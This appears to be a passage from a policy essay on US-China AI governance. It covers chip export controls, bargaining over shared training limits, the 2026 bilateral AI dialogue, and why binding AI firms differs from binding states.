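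According to Xinhua, the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance and help keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. None of the aims it reports would limit what members may build, so joining does not yet mean accepting limits in exchange for benefits. The organisation could still become a channel for Chinese models, training and equipment, with or without conditions.

Suppose a middle power values an American offer at 10, but the attached safety limit lowers that value by 4, to 6. China offers something worth 7 with no limit. The middle power will choose China unless the United States raises its offer above 11 or loosens the limit. If China attached the same limit, its offer would be worth only 3 and the original American offer would win. The shared limit would therefore save the United States money, but China would lose a customer and be worse off unless it got something else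 in return.

Brazil and Indonesia are well placed to bargain in this way. Both are founders of China's organisation, and both are among the five countries for which the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in November 2026. A government that has just lost easy access to American chips has more reason to ask China what it can supply.

For now, China probably offers buyers a stronger alternative in models than in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip technology, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an interest in making American controls look effective, but if he is roughly right, Washington can still attach conditions to large chip shipments without losing many customers. It has much less power over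 access to models, because buyers can download a capable Chinese model for free.

The United States and China could compete and still hold a limit, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when they stopped competing over the most dangerous products but sold reactors as before. The two countries could sell applications, ordinary models and small numbers of chips on whatever terms they liked, and agree on common conditions for very large clusters and for the weights of models that a test showed to have dangerous capabilities. They would need to agree on the test, which is harder than recognising a reprocessing plant.

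### Whether either power could be a recipient

China seems very unlikely to stop its frontier AI programme in return for American chips. It would be relying on a rival that was still building frontier AI, and it may not want the chips on offer. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own.

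The United States could in theory receive the economic benefits instead. China supplies many critical minerals, and in late 2026 a suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was close to expiring. Beijing could offer a guaranteed supply in return for limits on American AI. Washington would almost certainly refuse, since Bessent has described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and minerals would not make up for losing that lead.

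The United States and China are each more plausible as partners in a mutual limit, where each gives something up because the other does too. Economic benefits could then make up for an uneven bargain. Suppose that under a shared cap on training, the United States would lose 8 and China 5 from limiting themselves, and each would gain 7 from the other's restraint. China would come out 2 ahead and the United States 1 behind. If China transferred benefits worth 1.5 to the United States, both would gain 0.5. With different numbers, the United States could be the one making the transfer.

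The two governments would have trouble agreeing on those numbers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may reach its own conclusion about who is ahead. Each would also have a reason to claim that the cap hurt it more. This dispute would still be easier to manage than one over which power should stop alone.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

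The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about a cap. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but the ministry's spokesman later referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

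Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The second topic comes closest to the shared interest that Coe and Vaynman found behind the nuclear regime. In the same report, the Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, an idea the Trump administration is unlikely to welcome.

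On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Those methods could be useful later, since a limit based on a model's capabilities needs tests that both governments trust. But the two sides had still not settled the details of the incident channel when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

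After the talks in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Each side gives up very little, because few commanders want AI to start a war, and neither pays the other to comply.

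At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That week his administration had tightened its controls on chips for Chinese customers of foreign data centres, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027.

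Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A conditional exchange would require both governments to go well beyond anything they had discussed publicly by the end of November. The incident channel might still help if officials use it, by giving them practice in sharing bad news.

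### How binding firms differs from binding states

An agreement between governments restrains AI only if those governments can control their companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says that even a channel for governments to share AI incidents would first require each country to make its AI companies report serious ones. A limit on training would require much more, including licences, inspections and penalties in national law.

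A government can be less reliable than its leaders intend because every firm in the country must also comply. If a country has five frontier firms and each independently has a 98% chance of obeying the limit, the chance that all five do is about 90%. To raise that to 95%, each firm would need to be about 99% reliable. The government may also not know that a firm has broken the rules.

Gheorghe treats each nuclear supplier country as a single actor, because firms needed their government's approval to export. That was not always true. According to an account she cites, the American company Vitro International helped design India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a licence. The exception could be much larger for AI, since an American company can publish a model's weights without its government's approval.

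In other ways firms are easier to bind than states. A court can fine a firm or order it to stop, which no court can reliably do to a great power. Firms mainly want profits, so a large contract or access to a market might persuade one to accept a limit, without a security guarantee. Cloud companies and chip suppliers can also write conditions into their contracts. But competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, and a firm that accepts a limit alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

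A firm also cannot promise what its government will do. If the Pentagon or the Chinese army wanted a forbidden model, it could order one from another company or build its own. A deal with a state lasts only as long as the government supports it, but it can cover new companies as they appear. A deal with a firm does not cover employees who leave. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021, so a private agreement with OpenAI in 2020 would not have covered a developer that is now at the frontier.
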